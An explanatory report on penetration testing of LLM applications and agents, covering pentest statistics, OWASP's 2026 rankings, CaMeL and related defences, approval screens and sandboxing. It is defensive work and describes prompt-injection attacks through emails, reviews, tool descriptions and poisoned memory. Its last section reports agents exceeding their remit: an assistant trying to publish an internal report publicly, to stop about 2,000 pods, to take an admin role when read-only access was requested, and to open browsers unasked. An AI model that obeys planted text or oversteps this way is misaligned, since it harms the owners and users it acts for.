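*Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that NIST's Apostol Vassilev told a Black Hat audience that attacks on agentic applications by Coalfire, another security company, had succeeded 100% of the time. Without the number of applications tested and a definition of success, that figure could mean anything from one small leak in each application to complete control of them all.

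These groups tested different systems for different reasons, but none of them attributes most of the damage to a wholly new class of flaw. SiliconANGLE reports that many practitioners at the conference had seen the problems before. In Harang's words, "the problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new". Because the problems are familiar, it makes sense to hire people who can test ordinary software, and the missing access checks are harder to excuse.

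### How many findings are serious?

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes the most detailed figures. Its 2026 data come from more than 2,700 organisations, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026). Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that its testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM systems as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. The ratio between these two rates, about 2.7, has held for two years.

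Cobalt's ratio compares the share of findings that are serious, so it doesn't show that an LLM application has 2.7 times as many serious flaws. Suppose testers find three flaws in a chatbot, one of them serious, and 25 in an ordinary website, three of them serious. The chatbot has the higher share (33% compared with 12%), but the website has more serious flaws. The ratio would be more useful alongside the number of findings per test.

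The share also depends on what a firm counts as a security flaw. *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, from Edgescan, which also sells security testing, attributes 8% of the complex critical flaws that Edgescan's experts found in 2025 to jailbreaks. Harang had listed jailbreaking as "still not a security issue", except on a very generous reading. An owner who agrees with Harang would want to exclude jailbreaks before comparing an LLM application with a website.

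### How many get fixed?

Cobalt's clients fix flaws in LLM applications less often than flaws in any other type of system. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reports that clients fixed 21% of them in 2025, compared with 69% of serious findings across all software. The LLM rate rose to 38.4% in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026). That was the largest improvement for any type of system, but LLM applications still had the lowest rate. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) says that two serious flaws stay open for every one fixed, but a rate of 38.4% means about 1.6 stay open for every one fixed.

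*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the typical repair time also rose, from 19 days to 36. This may be a good sign, because the figure includes only flaws that organisations fixed, and it rises when they start fixing harder ones. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* interpreted the 19 days as evidence that organisations were fixing only the easiest problems.

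Help Net Security lists three reasons for the low repair rate: few employees understand both security and AI, many AI projects are too new to have established security routines, and some repairs depend on the company that supplies the model. The last reason applies to some findings much more than others. If the shop's payment service pays a £150 refund without a manager's approval, the shop's developers or their payment supplier can add the check. If the model obeyed the kettle email, the shop may have to wait for a better model, and the problem may never be completely fixed. Cobalt's published totals don't separate these two kinds of finding, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether missing access checks get fixed faster.

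It isn't always clear what counts as a repair. SiliconANGLE reports that NVIDIA's researchers found that an automatic mode in the code editor Cursor let agents run command files on a user's machine without explicit permission. After NVIDIA reported this in May 2025, Cursor's developer offered users a way to turn the mode off. A tester could reasonably close the finding because users can now disable the mode, or keep it open because users who never change the setting are no safer than before.

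More testing would produce more findings even if the software hadn't changed, so a rising number of findings doesn't show that applications are getting worse. Synack (2026), which sells testing, reported a 120% increase in AI and LLM test assignments on its platform in 2025.

### OWASP's incident data

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks to LLM applications solely on practitioners' judgement. In the 2026 edition, practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for the other quarter. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Software then sorted the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail.

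In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads say the weights are unequal because "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The table combines Help Net Security's account with the ranks in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) for the entries where the two kinds of evidence are most informative.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident record |
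|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Both placed it high |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both supported the rise |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing or money) | 10 | 6 | The vote drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

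The rise of excessive agency is consistent with what NVIDIA's testers saw in agents, and it is the best-supported change on the list because both the votes and the incidents support it. The fall of improper output handling to last place is less consistent with the tests. Two of NVIDIA's three leading findings in 2025 came from running or displaying the model's output without enough care. Muncaster reports that in Cobalt's survey of AI incidents, respondents blamed output handling for 41% of them and prompt injection for 34%.

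Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell in the ranking because other risks had become more urgent, not because it had become safe. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the entry was expanded to cover programs that automatically fetch whatever an answer links to. A tester who dropped output-handling checks because of the new rank would miss one of the best-documented ways to steal data from an LLM application.

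### Is prompt injection overrated?

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injections to a "defense effect", meaning that teams already block most attacks. Practitioners may instead be overrating a threat that attackers seldom use.

Testers' experience casts some doubt on OWASP's explanation. NVIDIA's red team still routinely gets past system prompts and second models that judge commands, and Brauchler found developers relying on guardrails that attackers could get around. Defences that testers beat so often can't be all that keeps skilled attackers out. But they could still stop most unskilled attackers, as they did in the hacking contest that Bozdemir and colleagues ran, so defences may explain part of the gap.

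The strongest models have also become much more resistant, which should increase the effect over time. Wilson disagrees, and told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models can learn to detect them. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 suggest the opposite, at least for its own models.

The idea that the threat is overrated also has some support. Researchers, not criminals, found EchoLeak, and it has no known victims. An attacker who can buy a stolen password may not bother to write an email that manipulates a model. But the lack of known victims is weak evidence, because victims are unlikely to notice attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

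How incidents are classified may matter as much as either explanation. EchoLeak began with prompt injection and ended with a leak of sensitive information. If software classifies such a case by the leak, the count for prompt injection leaves out an incident that it caused. Another catalogue, by AIMultiple, sorts its security cases by how attackers got in, and agent hijacking, usually through prompt injection, comes first.

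The word "incident" is also used loosely. Vulnerability databases include flaws that nobody has exploited. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, also includes research demonstrations and red-team findings, and has an entry for each kind of probe in NVIDIA's scanner garak. It had 7,725 entries in June 2026, close to OWASP's total, though that may be a coincidence. Such a count measures what people have published at least as much as what attackers have done.

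Cobalt's survey suggests that prompt injection does some harm outside the laboratory. About one organisation in five confirmed an AI-related incident. If prompt injection played a part in 34% of those incidents, and each organisation had only one, then roughly 7% of organisations had an incident involving prompt injection (0.2 × 0.34). This figure is rough, because respondents diagnosed their own incidents and Cobalt sells penetration tests.

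Counting injection attempts would do more to settle the argument than incident records can, because those records leave out the attempts that failed. If companies' logs showed many failed attempts, OWASP would be largely right. Few attempts would mean that attackers aren't very interested yet. Citadelo writes that successful injection in production is becoming rarer, but the first edition to use incident data can't establish a trend.

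On this evidence, the "defense effect" is plausible but unproven, and the first-place ranking makes more sense as a judgement of how many applications are exposed than of how often attackers succeed. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes from the high number of misinformation incidents that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but the number of incidents doesn't measure their cost.

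### Who gets tested, and who reports

Companies choose whether to pay for a penetration test. Those that do may be more careful than average, in which case the typical untested application is worse than the tested ones. Or they may be testing because the application handles money or medical records, where a fault is more likely to count as serious. Nobody can tell from the test results alone which effect is larger.

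Published results are also selective. Conference talks feature the attacks that worked, and testing firms have an interest in alarming figures because these help them find customers. They also benefit from figures that make their services look effective. Synack, for example, reported that its customers had cut their average repair time by 47% in the same announcement that described a growing threat. OWASP's ranking isn't free of such interests either. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that Wilson is also chief AI officer of the security company Exabeam.

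These biases affect the reported rates more than the evidence that a fault exists. A different set of clients could easily move Cobalt's 38.4% by ten percentage points, but NVIDIA's testers would still have extracted credentials from agents through a chat window.

Incident counts are probably too low. MIT warns that reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms, are voluntary and so give a biased sample. Vulnerability catalogues mostly cover products that many organisations use, so a company that fixes its own assistant will rarely create an entry. Some organisations also don't know whether they have had an incident. In the survey that SecurityBrief Asia describes, 20% reported an LLM-related incident in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Even if every definite answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 57%.

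## How do findings change an application's design?

The kettle email made the shop's assistant refund £60 in 3 of 60 runs, a success rate of 5%. The quickest fix is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to issue a refund because of something in an email. If this cuts the success rate to 1%, a customer who sends 20 such emails still has an 18% chance of at least one refund, down from 64%. A better-worded email may raise the success rate again.

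The shop could instead make the payment service refuse refunds on orders more than 30 days old. The kettle order is four months old, so the refund would fail whatever the model wrote. But a customer could send the same email about an order from last week, get a refund and keep the goods. The shop could prevent that too by taking the refund tool away from any model that reads customers' emails.

### From finding to retest

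To find the root cause, the tester works backwards from the damage, looking for places where ordinary code could have stopped it. In the kettle attack, the payment service accepted a refund outside the return period, and the gateway passed on a refund that no employee had requested. The application had also given the refund tool to a model that was reading a stranger's email. The shop's developers can fix each of these faults, and a direct tool-call test can confirm each fix. The most visible fault is that the model followed the email's instructions, and it is the only one the developers can't reliably fix.

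The developers then check the other tools for the same fault, and the testers retest the repair.

| Finding | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| A limit exists only in the prompt | The service that carries out the action enforces it | Send calls just above and below the limit, by every route to the service |
| A tool reads other users' records | Each call runs with the user's own login | Log in to two accounts and request each one's records from the other |
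| A search returns restricted passages | The search checks permissions before it returns anything | Search for a marker phrase in each role, and again after removing access |
| Answers load images from outside servers | The application removes outside images, and the browser blocks them | Put an image address on the screen by hand and watch the tester's server |
| Code written by the model can reach private files or the internet | The code runs in an isolated environment | Run code that looks for a marker file and contacts the tester's server |
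| The model's input contains a working key | The key moves out of reach, and the owner replaces it | Search inputs and logs for the new key, and try the old one |
| Planted text triggers an action the user is allowed to take | The model that reads the text loses the tool | Try new wordings, then call the tool directly from the same session |
| An approval screen repeats the model's description | Ordinary code builds the screen from the actual call | Make the description and the call disagree |

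Most of these repairs add a check or remove an ability without changing how the application works. Planted text that triggers an allowed action is harder to deal with because the user is entitled to take that action. The repair is usually to change which model reads which content.

### Limits that follow the user and the text

In his Black Hat talk, Brauchler described several patterns for such changes. One of them, trust binding, ties every tool call to the current user. The application's backend can attach the user's identity to each call or send all calls through the user's own session. Like any per-user login, this doesn't stop instructions in a stranger's email from leading the model to misuse the rights of the employee who opened it.

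Dynamic capability shifting changes the model's tools according to what it has read. Suppose a model can reboot a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. When an ordinary user's text enters the model's input, the application withdraws the reboot tool, because users may not reboot servers. When a stranger's text enters, it withdraws the purchase tool too. The code that runs the tools has to refuse calls to the withdrawn ones, because hiding them from the model isn't enough.

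To restrict the model's tools automatically, the application needs a trust label on each piece of data, a technique Brauchler calls trust tagging. The model may use only the tools that every label in its input permits. With strict labels, a single untrusted search result can disable most of an assistant's tools for the rest of the conversation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that reduces this problem. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it to the model would tighten the restrictions on the conversation. The model can still query a hidden result, but the answer has to fit a restricted format.

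### Keeping a stranger's text away from the model that acts

Brauchler also shows how to divide the work between two models. In his example of a bad design, a shopping assistant requests the weather from an outside service, and the model that reads the reply can also buy things. The reply contains an instruction to buy 100 copies of a book.

In the repaired version, a trusted model talks to the user and can make purchases. A second model, with few privileges, fetches the weather and reads product reviews. When the user asks about the weather, the application shows them the second model's answer but puts only a placeholder in the trusted model's copy of the conversation. The user then mentions needing a raincoat. The second model reads the reviews and recommends coat 33, and the application passes only that product number to the trusted model. When the user asks to buy the coat, the application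 asks them to confirm the purchase of coat 33.

Someone who posts a malicious review can still get a bad coat recommended but can't order 100 books, because the model that reads reviews can't buy anything and can pass on only a product number. Brauchler allows numbers, choices from a fixed list and other data that isn't text to cross between the models, since ordinary code can check them. The drawback is that the trusted model can't explain why coat 33 is good, because it never receives the reviews. The application has to send that question back to the model that reads them.

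Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the application loses |
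|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the attacker can influence the request | Any request the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email | Steps that depend on what the text says |
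| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, and the application combines the values | Get their own document misjudged | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined one reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the privileged model handles without seeing them | A planner that can react to the text |
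| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program processes | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal | Answers that respond to the user's wording |

The third column matters because several of these patterns protect the choice of action but not the action's content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the entire email. They therefore recommend combining patterns. Their ten case studies are worked designs, not experiments, so the best measurements of the patterns' drawbacks come from studies of CaMeL,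 a system that follows the code-then-execute pattern.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the channel's messages.
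2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable, with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The program passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model has to return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as coming from the messages.
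5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which authorise their holder to use a file.

A malicious message in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy in step 5 could prevent this by refusing any address from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so that policy would also block the legitimate message to Bob. The developer would have to take addresses from a trusted directory or have the user confirm them.

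Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as this one for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. This avoids running a long plan that a policy would block at the last step. But the map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

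### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL on four benchmarks. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3-max. The "tasks solved" columns are for runs without an attack.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: planted text | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
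| ASB: planted text and poisoned memory | 71.5% | 45.3% | 40.2% | 10.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 62.4% | 40.1% | 76.3% | 35.2% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 67.2% | 44.4% | 38.1% | 12.3% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo, the benchmark closest to the problem it was built for, but assistants using it solved about a third fewer tasks. It stopped fewer attacks on other benchmarks. On MCPTox, this is probably because the privileged model has to read tool descriptions to write its program, so a malicious description reaches it directly.

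Other studies agree that CaMeL protects against attacks but disagree on how many ordinary tasks it can still solve. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (about 30%). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it solved 67% in its early evaluation. The evaluations differed in the models they used and in how carefully CaMeL was set up. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing that result, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out.

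CaMeL also takes longer and uses more text. Li and colleagues found that it multiplied running time by 12.95 on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task needed 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as with no defence.

Some of these comparisons come from developers of rival systems. *SecureClaw* presents its own defence, which solved 59 of the 97 tasks. ToolFence, another defence, turns the user's request into a list of narrow permissions, and ordinary code checks each call against that list. It solved 64.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, let no attacks through and multiplied running time by only 1.63. But when a task needs a permission that isn't on the list, another model decides whether to grant it, so part of ToolFence is a guardrail. On AgentLAB, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded.

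*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE (which Ma helped create), reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Progent's smaller reduction came with weaker protection, as adaptive attacks still succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

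Better models lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL, but the trend is plausible, since a model that programs better should be better at planning for results it can't see.

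Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap between agents. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' records, where an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the summary to the attacker. Every agent ran CaMeL and followed its own rules.

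The repair sends instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent writes "send the provided content" as the instruction and passes the summary in a variable that the next agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks on each of the five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the repair. For the two strongest models, the repair reduced the share of tasks solved by a further amount of less than one percentage point.

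CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and pages it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and that roughly half of each plan was a fallback that never ran. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can also mislead the agent into following a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

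### Approval screens

When a design can't rule out a harmful action, the application can ask a person to approve it. Brauchler's slides show how this can fail when the model words the request. The model asks the user to approve a friend request, but its tool call transfers money, and the application carries out that call once the user agrees.

The application should build the approval screen from the tool call itself, using ordinary code. For a refund, the screen would show the order, the amount and the card that will receive the money. If the screen includes the model's explanation, it should label that text as the model's. The application must then run exactly the call the person approved, and only once. A tester can try to change the amount after approval or send the approved call twice.

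Li and colleagues tested how specific an approval needs to be. They collected proposed actions from tests in a simulated bank and added some that used a permission at the wrong stage or too many times. When a permission named only the tool, the system accepted 89% of the unauthorised actions. Checking where the arguments came from reduced this to 85%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and also limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The size of each drop depends on the mix of actions in the test, but the results show that permission to "use the payment tool" is far too broad.

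Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user reviewing an email can miss private data that an attacker has encoded in characters that don't appear on screen. The application can remove these characters before it shows and sends the email. They also note that reviewing an email is easy on a computer but much harder through a voice assistant. People who see too many approval requests may stop reading them, so Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need no approval, moving a file would need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need the full checks and stronger approval.

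### Sandboxes, network limits and short-lived credentials

Agents that run commands need limits outside the application too. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and systems a program can reach. NVIDIA advises running an agent's commands only in a sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure. The agent also shouldn't be able to write to files that another program will later run. Liu and colleagues used such files to attack programming tools.

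A list of permitted commands isn't enough to secure a coding agent, because the agent has to install software packages, and a package can run its own code during installation. NVIDIA's testers made a malicious package and asked agents to install it, which looked like a routine request. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing packages only from repositories the organisation has checked.

The owner limits outgoing traffic by blocking all connections except the few that the agent needs. Such limits slowed NVIDIA's own testers, which is some evidence that they work. But the limits didn't stop agents from revealing passwords and keys in the chat, which was a permitted connection.

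The keys therefore have to be out of the agent's reach. Developers often put them in environment variables, settings that a program reads from memory when it runs. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print them. NVIDIA recommends keeping keys in a separate secrets manager and giving them only to the process that needs them. If a task requires a credential, the agent's owner should issue one that covers only that task and cancel it when the task ends. An attacker who extracts it can then do little with it, and only for a short time. The tester can check both limits by trying the credential on a different task, and again after the first task ends.

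### A standard place for the checks

Developers currently build these checks differently for each agent platform. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how a platform should provide hooks (points where other software can intervene while an agent runs) and how safety policies can use them. An owner could then write a rule once and enforce it on several platforms.

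The standard's first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose company, Pillar Security, helped found the standard. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so buyers should check which one a product supports.

The shop can enforce its 30-day rule in a hook, but it still has to write the rule. The payment service still needs its own check, because the hook checks only the calls that pass through the agent platform. Testers should also switch off the policy software and see whether tool calls stop or go through unchecked.

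### Redesigning the support assistant

The invented shop doesn't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL, because its employees can choose the order and decide on the refund themselves. The new version works like this:

1. An employee opens an email and selects the order it concerns. Ordinary code ties the case to that order.
2. The model reads the email and the employee's request. Its only tool is the search of the help pages.
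3. The model returns a category from a fixed list, such as "return request", and a draft reply. The draft has blanks for order details, such as "[delivery date]".
4. Ordinary code fills the blanks from the selected order and displays the draft as plain text. If the employee sends it, it goes to the address on the customer's account, even if the email came from another address.
5. For a return request, the screen offers a refund form that shows the order, amount and card. The employee decides whether to submit it.
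6. The payment service checks the employee's login, the 30-day limit, the £100 limit and a daily total. The log records both the employee and the email that was open.

The shop also cancels the old service accounts for refunds and order lookups. Emails, delivery notes and help pages can no longer cause a refund, because no model has the refund tool. Emails can't expose another customer's details either, because the model never receives them. To confirm this, the tester repeats the eight attacks from the original ranking, tries the old accounts directly, and submits the new form for orders and amounts that the payment service should refuse.

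The redesign has costs:

| What the assistant could do | What happens now | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | An employee submits a form | Some time on every refund |
| Look up any order | An employee selects one order | One-step answers to emails about several orders |
| Read order details while writing | Code fills in the blanks afterwards | Replies that depend on the details, such as an apology for a parcel that is two days late |
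| Show formatted answers | The screen shows plain text | Product pictures and links |
| Use its earlier answers | Each request starts afresh | Follow-up questions that don't repeat the background |

If the form takes 20 seconds and the shop makes 30 refunds a day, the employees spend ten more minutes a day on refunds, which is worth it to remove the attack. The blanks may be a bigger nuisance, because many customers write about late parcels. The developers could partly fix this by having code calculate the delay and offer it as another blank.

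The model can still write a bad draft, and a malicious email can still influence what it writes. The design fails if an employee sends a false promise without reading it.

### Which losses are worth accepting?

The shop fares better because its employees usually know what they want before the model reads anything. Ma and colleagues compared tasks in which the user names the action, such as paying a particular bill, with tasks in which the user leaves the action to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list is at a web address. With no defence, their standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded between 43.3% and 63.9% of the time when the user named the action, and 87.5% of the time when outside text determined it.

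Strict designs have the most trouble with tasks in which the agent's actions depend on what it reads. A planner can't fix its actions in advance if they are listed in a document it isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences can't support such tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tests a programming language for secure agents, also found that some kinds of task require weaker protection. Developers using the language must write each exception explicitly, so a tester can see where protection is weaker.

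The newest models may make these sacrifices unnecessary. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, so CaMeL made it less useful without measurably improving security. The attacks came from a fixed list, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might succeed. The result still weakens the case for CaMeL in an assistant that can only take minor, reversible actions.

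The case for restricting an application is stronger when a single successful attack would do serious harm, but even then the owner doesn't have to restrict all of it. A mail assistant could read and sort all mail freely but need its owner's approval to send a file outside the company. If an assistant's main job is to act on strangers' requests, such as changing hotel bookings by email, no arrangement of models removes the conflict between following those requests and guarding against them. The hotel can use ordinary code to check that the sender owns the booking, let the assistant make only reversible changes, and leave cancellations and refunds to its staff.

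## What can still go wrong when every access rule holds?

A permission check can establish who is making a request and what that person may do, but not what they wanted. Suppose the mail assistant's owner asks it to delete last year's newsletters, and it deletes last year's invoices instead. The owner has the right to delete both, so the mail server allows it and an access test finds nothing wrong. An accounts assistant that confuses two suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one would pass the same test.

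Natanzi and Tang list "agency control" among the security goals for LLM applications, meaning that a model shouldn't exceed its user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy. Ordinary code can enforce privileges and policy once somebody writes the rules, but the user's intent may exist only in a sentence they typed to the model.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for this kind of harm in Claude Code, a coding agent that works with its user's own rights. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate in ordinary sessions is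 probably much lower, because the flagged sessions had already looked suspicious.

### Answers built from planted text

Some attacks don't need a tool. Suppose the shop's buyer asks an assistant which of two suppliers makes the more reliable kettle, and one supplier's brochure contains a passage written to sway the model. The buyer is allowed to read the brochure, so the search correctly returns it. The passage leads the assistant to recommend the less reliable kettle, and the buyer orders 500.

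In David C's example, the job applicant who hid a line in a CV also wanted a favourable judgement and didn't need access to anything. Planted text can hide its influence, as the EchoLeak email did by keeping itself out of Copilot's list of sources.

To test for slanted answers, OWASP recommends adding or editing a document through a route a real attacker could use, such as a wiki page or a comment on a support ticket, and measuring whether the answers shift. Like other tests of the model, this takes several runs before and after the change. How much a shift matters depends on what people do with the answer. OWASP gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that a user persuades to quote a price the dealer might then have to honour.

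People who favour treating the model as an untrusted user can reply that ordinary code can protect the reader like any other sink. If the application builds the list of sources from its own record of the model's input, planted text can't remove its source from the list. The EchoLeak email would have appeared there under an unfamiliar sender's name. Code can also copy prices and dates directly from the shop's records, but it can't determine whether a brochure's claims are true. A buyer who reads the brochure without an assistant may also be fooled, but knows that the supplier wrote it.

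### Approving out of habit

Several designs in the previous section rely on a person to approve the risky step. People tend to stop reading these approval requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, which could be reasonable because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

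The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Layered checks work best when each catches what the other misses, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to just 943.

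These results favour a guardrail over a human check, but the guardrail still let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A supporter of strict controls could accept these findings and ask people to approve fewer things. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read plans. The shop could require staff to review only unusual refunds, such as a customer's third in a month. With the owner's permission, a tester could occasionally add wrong refunds to the queue and count how many the staff catch.

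### Memory that acts in a later session

Suppose the mail assistant can also pay bills and keeps notes between conversations. A stranger posing as a supplier emails to say the supplier's bank account has changed, and the assistant saves the new account number in its notes. Three weeks later, the owner asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and the money goes to the stranger. Every access rule held, because the owner was entitled to read the note and to make the payment.

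The memory permission checks described earlier don't help here, because they control who can read a note, and in this case an authorized user is reading a note that an attacker wrote. Natanzi and Tang suggest labelling where stored text came from, keeping memories separate and checking whether they are out of date. Even CaMeL may not be enough, since it let some attacks through on the benchmark that combined poisoned memory with ordinary planted text.

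Brauchler's trust tagging could in principle solve the problem. The saved note would keep the stranger's trust label, and a model that loaded it would lose access to the payment tool. But if applied strictly, this would let one bad note disable payments in every session that loads it. Keeping bank details out of memory would be more practical. If the payment tool accepts only accounts from a list that staff maintain, the false number in the assistant's notes can't redirect a payment.

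To test this, the tester plants the email, lets the assistant process it and ends the session. The note may outlast the email, so the tester deletes the email before making an ordinary payment request in a new session. Stopping after the first session would reveal only that the assistant had saved a note.

### Jobs that need broad authority

An agent that looks after a company's servers can't do the job unless it can stop machines, change permissions and delete files.

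Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode blocked when Claude attempted them during the company's own work. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

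Less dramatic cases have the same cause. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look through a program's dependencies for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. He left the computer and came back to find the agent opening browser windows, although nobody had told it to use a browser. This happened on a personal computer, but the same initiative could do damage on a company's live servers.

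Ordinary code could have stopped all three actions at Anthropic. A network rule can block public sites, a cap can limit how many machines one command stops, and a permission system can prevent agents from granting administrator roles. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and rules are much easier to think of after a near miss. Sandboxes have a similar drawback. Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

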